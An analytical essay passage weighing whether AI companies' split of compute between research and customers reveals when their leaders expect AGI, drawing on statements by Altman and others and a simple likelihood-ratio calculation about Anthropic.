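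The companies' spending choices are better evidence for this reading. OpenAI kept serving free users in 2025, and Anthropic didn't move more compute to research in 2026, although it could probably have afforded to. Musk expects the share of SpaceX's compute used to train Grok to fall to about 10% at the same time that he expects AI to master almost every digital task. Someone who takes these choices at face value could reasonably conclude that the leaders expect AGI later than they say, or are less sure of it. Concluding that they don't expect it at all is a much bigger step.

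The record could also fit short timelines. Leaders who expect AGI in a few years need revenue to buy compute, and a company that orders too much can go bankrupt before its forecast comes true. Altman also told a16z that OpenAI would not have been building data centres so aggressively if it had only its current models, and that its leaders "get to see a year or two in advance". He was describing OpenAI's total compute orders, which might reflect its leaders' expectations more directly than the division between research and customers does. But a company that expected only a very large market for chatbots and coding tools might order just as much.

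A company's R&D share supports the theory that its leaders expect AGI soon only if that share is more probable under the theory than under the alternative. If the theory is compatible with a share of 14% and also with one of 74%, finding a share in that range does not by itself support it.

Mowshowitz takes a position between these two in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He writes that Anthropic's actions "do not seem to fully reflect this optimism", but accepts that some caution makes sense unless its leaders are willing to risk everything.

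The remaining reading, that the division of compute is weak evidence either way, has the most support. The models in which customers pay for research predict similar shares over a wide range of timelines, and Epoch AI's argument for an even split doesn't depend on AGI. The companies' shares have mostly followed customer demand. Still, several of their clearest choices suggest longer timelines than their leaders announce, so someone who took the announcements literally should become somewhat less confident in them.

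If the division of compute is weak evidence of when companies expect AGI, an estimate has to rely more on other evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that AI company leaders gave the same warnings about AI's dangers before they had companies, and in some cases before they worked in the industry. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, since the leaders had nothing to sell at the time. But the warnings are mostly about how dangerous AI could become, and a person can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still expect AGI to be 20 years away.

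Suppose Anthropic's R&D share has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, because its accounts leave such a wide range of possible shares, and its choice not to move more compute to research has a ratio of 0.7. Treating the two as independent gives a combined ratio of 0.63, which lowers an estimate of 50% to 39%, though this exaggerates their combined effect. A single piece of evidence with a ratio of about 1.6 would bring the estimate back to 50%. The warning about accelerating research in Anthropic's prospectus, which Rijo reported, could be such evidence. A company whose leaders expected slow progress would have had little reason to include it, so 1.6 seems a modest value.
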